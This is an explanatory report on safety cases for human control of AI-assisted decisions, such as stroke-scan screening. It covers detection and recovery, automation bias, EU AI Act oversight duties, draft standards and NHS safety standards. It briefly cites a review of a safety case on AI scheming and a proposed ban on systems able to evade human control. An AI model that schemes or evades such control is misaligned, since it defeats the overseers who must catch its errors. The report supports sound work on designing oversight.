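# Safety cases for human control of high-consequence AI-assisted decisions

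## What a safety case is, and what it means for people to stay in control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, and a regulator or another outside reader decides whether to accept them. Engineers call the wider work of producing and checking grounds for confidence in a system "assurance", so safety cases and security cases are both kinds of "assurance case".

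Researchers now write safety cases for AI as well. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers studying the most capable general-purpose models have mostly asked whether the model itself is dangerous, apart from any particular place of use. A hospital or an army that buys an AI system must also ask whether the people using it will notice when it goes wrong. A doctor may read a scan that software has already labelled, or an officer may approve a target that software has picked out. Each is making an AI-assisted decision, meaning one that a person formally makes or approves on the basis of an AI's output. Everyone involved tends to assume that someone will notice if the software goes wrong, and a safety case for human control requires somebody to prove it.

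### The parts of a safety case

A hospital might use software to screen the head scans of people who may be having a stroke. If a scan shows no bleeding, a doctor may give a drug that dissolves clots. The drug helps a patient with a blocked artery but can kill one with a bleed in the brain, so it is dangerous for the software to miss a bleed. A much simplified safety case for this hypothetical hospital might read as follows.

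- Top claim: in this emergency department, doctors who use the screening software can detect the bleeds it misses, limit the harm and recover from it.
  - Argument: a missed bleed injures a patient through a chain of events, and staff can break the chain at three points, so the case takes each point in turn.
    - Subclaim 1: doctors notice at least nine in ten missed bleeds before anyone gives the drug.
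      - Evidence: a test in which the hospital slipped 60 scans with known misses into the ordinary workload. Doctors caught 59.
    - Subclaim 2: if a doctor raises the alarm after the drug has started, nurses stop it within two minutes.
      - Evidence: timed drills.
    - Subclaim 3: the hospital can treat the patient, trace others whom the same fault affected, and go on reading scans without the software.
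      - Evidence: a rehearsal with the software switched off, and a trial search of the patient records.
  - Assumption: a radiologist is on duty whenever the software is running.
  - Defeater: all 60 test scans went through on weekday mornings, and at night one doctor reads scans for the whole hospital.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The argument is the reasoning that shows how the lower claims support the higher one, and evidence is the test, record or analysis that the reasoning ultimately relies on. The hospital offers no support for its assumption, so a reader who doubts the assumption should also doubt everything that depends on it. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

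Engineers mostly draw such trees in one of two notations. One is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard and named after its three kinds of node. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the argument node is optional where the step from subclaims to claim is obvious to the intended readers. Rushby (2024) describes a stricter descendant of CAE called Assurance 2.0, which adds defeaters and allows numerical claims, for instance that a system fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it is needed.

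Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its diagrams show more detail. In the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from SCSC, a British body for safety engineers, a rectangle holds a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram holds the reasoning (a "strategy") and a circle points to evidence (a "solution"). Context, assumptions and justifications each have a symbol too, so a reader can see under what conditions the author means the claim to hold. No claim may support itself, even indirectly. The 2021 version also lets a critic draw a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to the part it challenges, and cross out that part if the challenge succeeds.

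It matters which part of the argument a reviewer challenges. The test result in the stroke case is sound, since doctors did catch 59 of 60, so a reviewer has no reason to cross it out. The mistake is to infer a claim about all hours from a morning test. SCSC warn against confusing bad evidence with a bad inference from good evidence. Because the inference is at fault here, the hospital should test at night rather than repeat the morning test. SCSC also state that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

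A tidy diagram can hide weak evidence. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends the same structure for AI and gives an example. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust, the argument is that developers trained it on deliberately distorted inputs, and the evidence is documentation of that training. The documentation shows that the training took place, but it would take a test on new distorted inputs to show whether the training worked. Similarly, a certificate shows that a radiologist attended a course on the software's errors, but not whether she can catch one.

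### Piper Alpha and the turn from rules to arguments

Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Their use spread offshore because of the Piper Alpha accident of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 men.

The British government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to find out why. Vielvoye (1990), who reported Cullen's findings for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, describes how the night shift tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its pipework. The plate in the valve's place leaked, and the escaping liquid exploded. To prevent such accidents, the platform required a permit to work for every maintenance job, a form meant to keep one crew's job from clashing with another's. But staff operated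 the system "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner", as Cullen recalled in a speech thirty years later. Managers heard no complaints about the permits and, by Vielvoye's account, assumed that all was well. Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and June 1988 but missed deficiencies that Cullen thought were easy to find.

Cullen's first recommendation, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, accepted the plan, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). The regulator would have to accept a new platform's case before work began, and new regulations would mainly set goals and leave operators to decide how to meet them.

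A subsea isolation valve can shut off a pipeline at the seabed. Piper Alpha had none, but Cullen advised against an immediate rule requiring them on every platform. As a minister explained in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, operators should instead demonstrate, in the safety case, adequate provision against the hazards from their pipelines. An operator might fit a valve on one platform and use another measure on the next, but had to show that the provision was adequate for each. Cullen did want to keep detailed rules in some areas, so the new regime never relied on argument alone.

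Britain's offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. In *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the burden of proof on those who create the risks and notes that running an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence. HSE surveyed operators, worker representatives and inspectors, all of whom work within the regime, and the great majority thought it the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Habli and colleagues write that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, before there is conclusive evidence that it works, and some safety cases have failed badly.

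### Detecting, limiting and recovering

In a safety case, human control means people's demonstrated ability to detect an AI's errors, limit their effects and recover from them. For example, a doctor detects an error when she notices a bleed that the software missed. She limits its effects by withholding a drug that could worsen the bleeding, or by having the drug stopped if the patient is already receiving it. The hospital recovers by treating the patient, finding others affected by the error and continuing to work without the software.

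Detection comes first because people have to notice an error before they can limit it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. Failures in the later abilities then add to those in detection. Suppose doctors notice nine in ten missed bleeds, and in nine in ten of those they keep the drug from doing harm. Then 81 of every 100 misses end harmlessly and 19 do not, before counting any harm that later treatment can repair.

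A signature proves very little about these abilities. A radiologist who studied the scan for five minutes and one who clicked straight through it leave the same mark in the file. It doesn't show whether the radiologist could have spotted an error, whether a refusal would have stopped the treatment in time, or whether anyone could have put things right afterwards. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose designers include a person to tick a box but make no provision for that person's judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reaches a similar view in its *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which says that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Habli and colleagues also point to workplaces where staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A junior doctor who fears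 the consequences of pressing "reject" hardly has that option. The permits on Piper Alpha were approvals too, but the night shift did not know about the missing valve.

Human oversight is the assigned activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. People have control only if they can do this successfully. Someone can oversee a system diligently and still not control it, because the errors are invisible on her screen or the harm occurs before she can act. Manheim and Homewood instead define control as operational, happening before or during use, and oversight as happening afterwards or belonging to management and policy. Their distinction helps a designer decide who should act and when, but it does not separate the activity from its success, which a safety case must show. They do agree that a developer who reports a human in the loop has not shown meaningful supervision,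 and must argue that the method of supervision is sufficient for the risk.

Oversight takes more than one form. A person "in the loop" reviews each decision before it takes effect, but may have only seconds to spend on it. A person "on the loop" supervises a running system that makes many decisions, and steps in when something looks wrong. This supervisor sees alarms, samples and summary figures, so he misses errors that set off no alarm. He also cannot count on the AI to hand over unusual cases. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS paper, lists reliable handover among the myths because most systems are poor at detecting their own limits. Manheim and Homewood note that miscommunication and alert fatigue can lead to failures even in aviation and with hospital infusion pumps, where engineers set strict limits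 on the automation and people monitor it continuously.

Evidence for one arrangement therefore does not apply to the other. If the stroke hospital saved time by having radiologists open only every tenth scan, its result of 59 out of 60 would provide no evidence about the scans that nobody opened.

### Automation bias and common-cause failure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. How strongly it affects radiologists or targeting officers has to be measured by experiment, but a simple calculation shows why a safety case must account for it. Suppose the software misses one bleed in ten, and a doctor working alone also misses one in ten. If their errors were unrelated, one bleed in a hundred would get past both. Now suppose the doctor accepts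 half of the software's "no bleeding" labels without really looking. Of every 100 bleeds the software missed, she then misses the 50 she didn't check and 5 of the other 50. Between five and six bleeds in a hundred now get past both, even though the hospital still formally has two checks.

A common-cause failure occurs when one weakness defeats several safeguards, or several pieces of evidence, at once. Piper Alpha's managers had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a deluge system to spray water on a fire, but Cullen found that the initial explosion made both useless. In the stroke hospital, a blurred scan could mislead both the software and the doctor. It could also mislead the expert who decided which test scans contained a bleed, and the test would then overstate how well the doctors do.

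### What makes a decision high-consequence

The most obvious sign of a high-consequence decision is that people may die if it is wrong. It also matters whether anyone can undo the result. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which a bank can still correct by reversing the transaction, even if it discovers the fraud late. A doctor cannot take back a drug that has already caused a fatal bleed, and an officer cannot recall a missile that has landed. In such cases, recovery is limited to caring for survivors and preventing a repeat, so safety depends almost entirely on detecting the error in time.

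The outcome seldom shows whether a decision was right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that another hospital admitted him that night, and whoever orders an air strike may never learn who was in the building. Sometimes the feedback is misleading. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where software directs patrols. Officers record crime in the places they patrol, and their records then seem to confirm the software's forecast. Nuclear warning is the extreme case, because no crew has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack against which to check its judgment.

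EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. When the outcomes of decisions are hidden, a year without reported errors is poor evidence of control, just as the lack of complaints on Piper Alpha was poor evidence that the permits worked. A hospital that has noticed none of its errors has the same record as one that has made none. To tell them apart, someone has to give the staff cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

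## Which rules demand proof of human control, and what proof they accept

Most laws on human control require something vague, such as "effective" oversight, and leave whoever writes the safety case to work out what would prove it. Few require a specific test, such as a hospital giving its staff cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. The writer therefore has to find out what the law requires, who will judge the proof and when it is due.

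### Finding the rule that applies

Which rules apply, and what proof they accept, depends mostly on the product's intended use. Image-recognition software that sorts holiday photographs faces few rules, while similar software that looks for bleeding in the brain is a medical device. Regulators generally determine the intended use from the maker's statement of what the product is for, so that statement is the first document to read.

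The author also has to know who is responsible for what. The EU's AI Act separates the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", which uses it. In the stroke example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The company has to show that its product allows doctors to oversee it, and the hospital has to show that it has assigned suitable people to oversee it.

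Companies outside the EU must comply with the EU AI Act if they sell there, so a British firm that sells stroke software in Leeds and Lyon must satisfy both the NHS and EU law. Older copies of the Act contain outdated dates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an officer who approves targets works under military policy instead.

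### Lists and arguments

Regulators demand proof in two broad ways. Some list what a product must have, and if a company follows a recognised technical standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements. Anyone who disagrees must show why. The AI Act takes this approach. Other regulators set a goal and require each operator to argue that its own installation meets it, as British offshore operators have had to do since the Piper Alpha inquiry. The NHS in England asks for the same kind of argument about its software.

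A list of requirements tells a small company what to build before it spends its money. It also lets buyers compare products, and an inspector can easily see that a stop button is missing. But a committee writing one standard for every hospital and employer in Europe cannot know that one hospital has a single doctor reading all the scans at night. A hospital that makes its own safety case has to examine how its night shift is staffed.

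The problem with safety cases is that the organization writing one chooses what to claim. One hospital might promise to catch half of the bleeds its software misses, and another might promise to catch nine in ten. Both could produce a well-argued safety case, so a reviewer has to decide that half is not enough. If the reviewer is weak or absent, nobody will make that decision.

For human control, an argument is still better than a list, because whether people catch an error depends on who they are and what else they have to do at the time. A list is useful mainly as a minimum. The two approaches also overlap more than they seem to. A provider may comply with the AI Act without following any standard, but it must then show by its own tests and reasoning that it meets the requirements. Every provider has to do this until the European standard on human oversight is finished.

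### What the provider must show under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), goes through it paragraph by paragraph in a non-binding guide for companies.

The first paragraph requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. A tired doctor clicking "accept" without looking is surely foreseeable, so a provider that assumes an attentive doctor has left out a risk it has to consider.

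The third paragraph ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider can therefore shift much of the work to the deployer. For example, if the manual requires a radiologist to check every scan, the hospital must provide the radiologist.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

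- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it causes no further harm.

A provider could "enable" all this with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, without knowing whether any doctor has ever caught an error. The item on automation bias is especially easy to meet, since a doctor can know about the tendency and still follow a wrong label. But the first paragraph refers to effective oversight, and it is hard to see how a company could defend the word "effectively" after a patient's death if it had measured nothing. Lawyers could argue for either reading, but a provider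 that tests whether its users catch errors is safe under both.

AESIA's guide could also support either side. It says effective oversight needs a human present at some point in the process and a system whose reasoning and results people can interpret. Presence alone is a low bar, but the guide also includes a measure called "forced error", which, judging by its name, would involve planting mistakes to keep people alert.

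AESIA illustrates the danger with an insulin pump. A faulty device misreads a patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, no doctor supervises the prescription, and the patient injects it. AESIA blames the missing supervision, but a doctor who saw only the same faulty reading would probably have approved the dose. She would need a second measurement to catch the error, and Article 14 does not expressly require one.

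The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. No other part of the article specifies how many people must check. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

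### What the deployer must show under Article 26

The hospital's own duties are in Article 26. The main ones are these:

- It must use the system in line with the provider's instructions.
- It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.
- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose.
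- It must monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell workers before it introduces a system at their workplace and, for many systems, tell the people whom the decisions concern.

Healthcare guidance from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, includes the duties on input data and suspension, which both bear directly on control. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the software was built for, it has to ask whether the old results still hold. Somebody on duty at night must also have the power to switch the software off.

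A rota, a job description and a training certificate would do much to satisfy an inspector that the hospital had assigned suitable people. Article 26 does not oblige the hospital to measure a detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that staff notice in time, so a hospital that wants to know it will have to do more than the article requires. The hospital may also want to keep its logs for longer than six months, because a missed bleed can come to light a year later, and it would then need the logs to find other patients affected by the same fault.

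The 2026 amendments weakened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now have to take measures to support that understanding. The people a hospital assigns to oversee a high-risk system still need competence and training under Article 26, but a provider can no longer assume that everyone else on the ward has had to learn the basics of AI.

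### Who assesses the system, and from when

A system can count as high-risk because of its field of use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the fields, which include employment, education and access to essential services. Providers of most systems in these fields assess their own conformity and sign a declaration. The exception is biometrics, where a provider that has not fully applied a recognised standard needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. A government designates the notified body, but the provider pays it.

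For a regulated product, the assessor who checks it under its own safety law also checks the AI requirements. Stroke software normally takes this route, because EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis. Software that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service falls under Annex III, and its provider can assess it without an outside body. Lives depend on both, so the route is a poor guide to how much is at stake. National market surveillance authorities can investigate both types of software once they are on sale.

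These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will therefore apply to the ambulance software first and to the stroke software eight months later.

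Legislators gave late standards as one reason for the delay. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025. But the dates in the law no longer depend on the standards, so providers will have to comply in December 2027 even if the oversight standard is still missing.

Cuatrecasas describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. Under Article 111, these systems generally have to comply only after their design changes significantly, so a hospital might run an old version of the stroke software for years without an Article 14 assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate compliance date for systems intended for public authorities, which a public hospital should check.

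A provider might also argue that its product is not high-risk. The amending regulation narrows "safety component" to parts that the provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A component that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies. That gives companies a reason to understate their products' role in safety, so a buyer should compare the sales brochure with the provider's stated purpose. The argument would not help the maker of the stroke software, because that software is itself a medical device. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

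### The draft European standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have drafted a standard, prEN 18229-3, that would spell out Article 14. Germany's standards body, DIN, sells its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from €105.20, but the contents list is free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not how much it would require.

Older guidance can send readers to the wrong document. VDE and AESIA both refer to a planned Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the draft Part 1 released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Oversight is now in Part 3, which the drafters intend mainly for organisations that put AI on the market, in any sector. A hospital could use Part 3 to question a supplier, but it would be less help in proving anything about the hospital's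 own doctors.

The requirements start in clause 5 with risk scenarios, followed by a "reaction timeframe" (5.2.2). For the stroke software, a sensible way to set the timeframe would be to compare the minutes between a wrong label and the drug being given with the minutes a doctor needs to notice and object. Clause 5.2.4 covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A buyer should read this clause first, because it could oblige the provider to add another safeguard, or it could let the provider carry on after documenting why nobody can step in. The neighbouring clauses cover selecting and documenting measures, overload and conflict, and reviewing who has which oversight task.

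Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review (5.3.2) would include a weekly audit of the software's labels. It could reveal a fault and protect later patients, but it comes too late for anyone who has already had the drug.
- Alert-triggered intervention (5.3.3) depends on a warning. If the software labels a scan "no bleeding" with high confidence, it may give none.
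- Continuous monitoring (5.3.4) has someone watching throughout, which is costly and tiring.

None of these headings mentions holding back an output until a person has reviewed it. Clause 5.8.1 does, but it covers remote biometric identification. A provider of diagnostic software should therefore not assume that any of the three categories will suit an irreversible decision.

Clause 5.4 sets conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk" (5.4.2). If the final text firmly limits the risk that a provider may pass on, it would close much of the gap in Article 14. Clause 5.5 also goes beyond the Act by adding testing for automation bias (5.5.2) to awareness of it (5.5.1). But these two subclauses together take up less than a page, according to DIN's page numbers, which leaves little room for details such as how many errors to plant in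 a test or what share of them people must catch. The provider would probably have to decide those details itself and defend its choice.

Clause 5.7 follows one on interpreting outputs and training the overseers, and it lists functions that the overseer must be able to use. In the stroke hospital, a doctor might disregard the output (5.7.2) by reading the scan as though the software had produced no label. She might override it (5.7.3) by replacing "no bleeding" with "bleeding", or reverse it (5.7.4) by canceling a drug order that followed from the label. A safe-state transition (5.7.5) would take the software out of service in an orderly way, so that unread scans go to a doctor instead of sitting in the software's queue. These functions all act on the software and its output, not on the patient.

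The draft goes into more detail on remote biometric identification. Its headings there cover reviewers' competence and the mechanisms that keep reviewers independent of each other (5.8.3). Two reviewers who can see each other's answers may provide only one independent check. The remaining clauses cover documentation, and an annex maps the standard to the Act's requirements.

The public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), anyone in a member country with a stake in the subject could comment, including people outside the national standards body. Two weeks after the close, the European Parliament's researchers counted one finished standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and described the rest as under development. No result of the enquiry vote has appeared since.

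If the vote is positive, publication could come quickly. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports an emergency measure that lets the standards bodies publish key AI Act drafts without the usual second, formal vote. The drafters still have to deal with the comments, and the presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Until then, the text of prEN 18229-3 may change, even if a supplier already advertises compliance with it.

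ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is a similar international document. It extends an earlier technical specification, TS 8200, and applies to organisations of all types. Its enquiry closed on 16 February 2026, and the German catalogue lists it as a draft. As it is guidance, the author of a safety case may borrow its methods, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

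### The clinical safety case in the NHS

In England, makers of health IT already have to write safety cases under the NHS standard DCB0129, and hospitals and other organisations that use their products have to do so under DCB0160. Both standards require a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. They also require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

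For the stroke software, the manufacturer would start with a hazard such as "the software labels a bleed as no bleeding". It would judge how severe and how likely the harm could be, record what reduces the risk, and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The hospital takes this report and assesses the hazards in its own wards. It cannot simply adopt the manufacturer's conclusion, because only the hospital knows that one doctor covers the night.

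"A clinician reviews the output" is an obvious entry for the column that records what reduces the risk, and it is a claim of human control. Both organisations are supposed to verify that their risk controls work, so the claim needs evidence. The best evidence would be a seeded-error test, like the stroke hospital's 60 planted scans. But the standards cover health IT in general and set no detection rate for AI errors, and a hospital could offer a training record instead.

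The weak point of these standards is who reviews the safety case. Unlike an offshore operator, a hospital can start using the software before any regulator has accepted its safety case. The hospital's own safety officer and managers approve it, and the buyer is usually the only outsider who reads the manufacturer's report. The standards can help a hospital a great deal if its safety officer is stubborn, but otherwise they may produce only paperwork.

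The clinical safety case is one of several checks. Minutes of the National AI Commission, an expert body that advises the British government on AI in healthcare, list medical device regulation, evaluation by NICE (which assesses treatments for the NHS) and professional regulation alongside the clinical safety standards. The stroke software may need to pass all of them, and none is designed solely to find out whether doctors notice the software's mistakes.

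### What Britain may ask for next

The same commission published its proposals on 10 September 2026. MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator that set up the commission, summarises them in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers with L-plates, and gain fuller authorisation once shown to perform safely in real use. Monitoring would continue throughout the product's life. This would be a large change for safety cases, because a case would have to stay true after approval and the regulator would see the data.

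HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also proposes that contracts state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each commit to, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. If the manufacturer relies on a doctor to catch bleeds the AI misses, the contract could state this, and the hospital could ask for test results or a lower price before it signs.

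HTN reports that the commission also found that many makers of AI-enabled devices place their own products in Class I, the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. The commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, during design and testing. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that England's health safety investigators welcomed this recommendation. Of all the proposals, it comes closest to testing whether a doctor would spot the error under real working conditions.

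In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), but the MHRA still has to turn them into rules. A hospital that buys stroke software today writes its safety case under DCB0160.

Outside healthcare, Parliament has been blunter about human oversight, while the government has been less forthcoming. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the mere presence of a human is not enough. It also objected that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often in a worse position to find the faults.

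Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, describes the AI Bill the committee wants. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them, and everyone in the supply chain would owe a duty of due diligence. The bill would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to reply passed with no commitments. The committee's finding is therefore not binding, but it is still a fair indication of what a sceptical reader will ask.

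### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who must show what | Accepted evidence | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider: people can effectively oversee the system | Technical documentation, backed by a listed standard or the provider's own tests and reasoning | The provider itself for most Annex III uses; a notified body for most diagnostic software and some biometrics |
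| AI Act, Article 26; same dates | Deployer: competent people with authority oversee the system, and use stops if it presents a risk | Assignments, training records, logs, incident reports | Market surveillance authorities, after use begins |
| prEN 18229-3; draft | Provider: the system supports oversight and intervention | No presumption of conformity yet | Nobody yet; later, whoever assesses Article 14 |
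| ISO/IEC 42105; draft guidance | Nobody has a duty to follow it | Useful for methods only | Nobody |
| DCB0129; in force in England | Manufacturer: the product's clinical risk is acceptable | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Its own Clinical Safety Officer, then the buyer |
| DCB0160; in force in England | Hospital: the clinical risk is acceptable on its own wards | Hazard log and clinical safety case report for local use | Its own Clinical Safety Officer and managers |
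| National Commission proposals; accepted, not yet rules | Manufacturer and hospital: the device stays safe in use | Results from supervised use and continuous monitoring | MHRA |
| Joint Committee proposals; no government commitment | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI: due diligence | To be set by law | A proposed AI regulator |

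## Stating the claim that people remain in control

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the NHS standards set the share of an AI's errors that doctors must catch, so whoever writes the safety case has to decide what to promise. A claim of human control is useful only if a bad test result could refute it. "A radiologist reviews every scan" is not useful in this sense, because a hospital can prove it from the rota and it would still be true if the radiologists had never caught an error.

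Even specialists skip this step. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes the company for relying on a standard of human oversight that was "asserted, not demonstrated". *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the decision. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) notes that some people in these systems correct errors, while others justify decisions, slow them down or take responsibility for them. A radiologist who is there mainly to take responsibility can fulfill that role without catching any errors.

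### A claim that a test could refute

Consider an invented hospital whose software sorts 20,000 emergency head scans a year into "bleeding" and "no bleeding". Its safety case might make this claim:

> When version 4.2 of the software wrongly labels a scan "no bleeding", our staff radiologists, each reading at most ten scans an hour, will notice before treatment begins at least 70% of the bleeds that could kill or disable a patient. This claim applies until 31 December 2027. We will withdraw it earlier if the supplier changes the software, if the workload exceeds the limit for more than a week, or if a test puts the figure below 70%.

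Each phrase in the claim gives a reviewer something to check. The claim covers only the decision whether to treat a patient as free of bleeding. A claim about "diagnosis" would also include false alarms, which harm different patients and need their own figure. Habli and colleagues separate missed cases from false alarms in an example about a satellite that looks for wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite photographs and inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. A separate requirement limits false alarms to the existing service's average of 52 a month. Anyone with the records can check whether the system met these figures, and a claim about doctors can take the same form.

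The claim includes the version number because doctors learn how a program tends to behave. They may learn that it misses thin bleeds along the skull, but the next version may miss something else. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can update a model without the system owner having any control over the change. The hospital should therefore require its supplier to announce changes.

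The hospital also has to say which people its claim covers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note in an example about head scans that hospitals may send scans to outside firms at night. Those firms may use a different AI. The words "on our own staff" exclude them, so the hospital would need another claim for the scans they read.

The workload limit has to match real shifts. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care units where the official procedure requires nurses to wait for a written prescription before giving an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may ask for the drug immediately and write the prescription later. A safety case that copied the official procedure would misdescribe how these units work in emergencies.

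Severity matters because a high average can hide a low catch rate for the worst errors. Suppose the software misses 80 bleeds in a year, of which 50 are minor and 30 could kill the patient. If doctors catch all 50 minor bleeds but only 6 of the dangerous ones, they have caught 70% of the missed bleeds overall but only 20% of the dangerous ones.

The claim has an end date because nobody can honestly vouch for how attentive a radiology department will be in ten years, with different people in it. Habli and colleagues propose a system-level claim without such a limit, that an AI system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", which is a sensible goal for a system.

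Authors most often leave out the findings that would make them withdraw the claim. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring and management of the system in use. Many studies also claimed that an AI was no worse than some baseline, without setting a threshold or establishing whether the baseline was safe. A hospital that has bought AI software and cut a radiologist's post has a strong incentive to explain away a poor result, which is harder to do if it set the threshold in advance.

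The nuclear industry offers a precedent for treating human performance as a claim that needs proof. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation assessed the UK HPR1000 reactor design, it examined how the company behind the design had identified, analysed and substantiated its "human-based safety claims". The regulator has also published research on handling such claims when people work through computers, as radiologists do.

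### Fewer patients harmed, less human control

A simple calculation can supply the 70% in the hospital's claim. The following figures are all invented. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 scans a year show bleeding, which makes 1,000 bleeds, and the software misses 8% of them, or 80. Doctors catch 70% of the misses, or 56. Later checks, such as a second reading the next morning, catch half of the remaining 24 before they cause serious harm, so 12 patients a year are seriously harmed.

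Harm = scans × prevalence × AI miss rate × (1 − detection rate) × (1 − recovery rate)

= 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12

The author can also use the formula to calculate what share of the misses doctors must catch to keep harm within a set limit. If the hospital decides it can tolerate at most 12 harmed patients a year, and the other figures hold, its doctors must catch at least 70% of the misses. If they catch only 40%, the number of harmed patients doubles to 24 a year.

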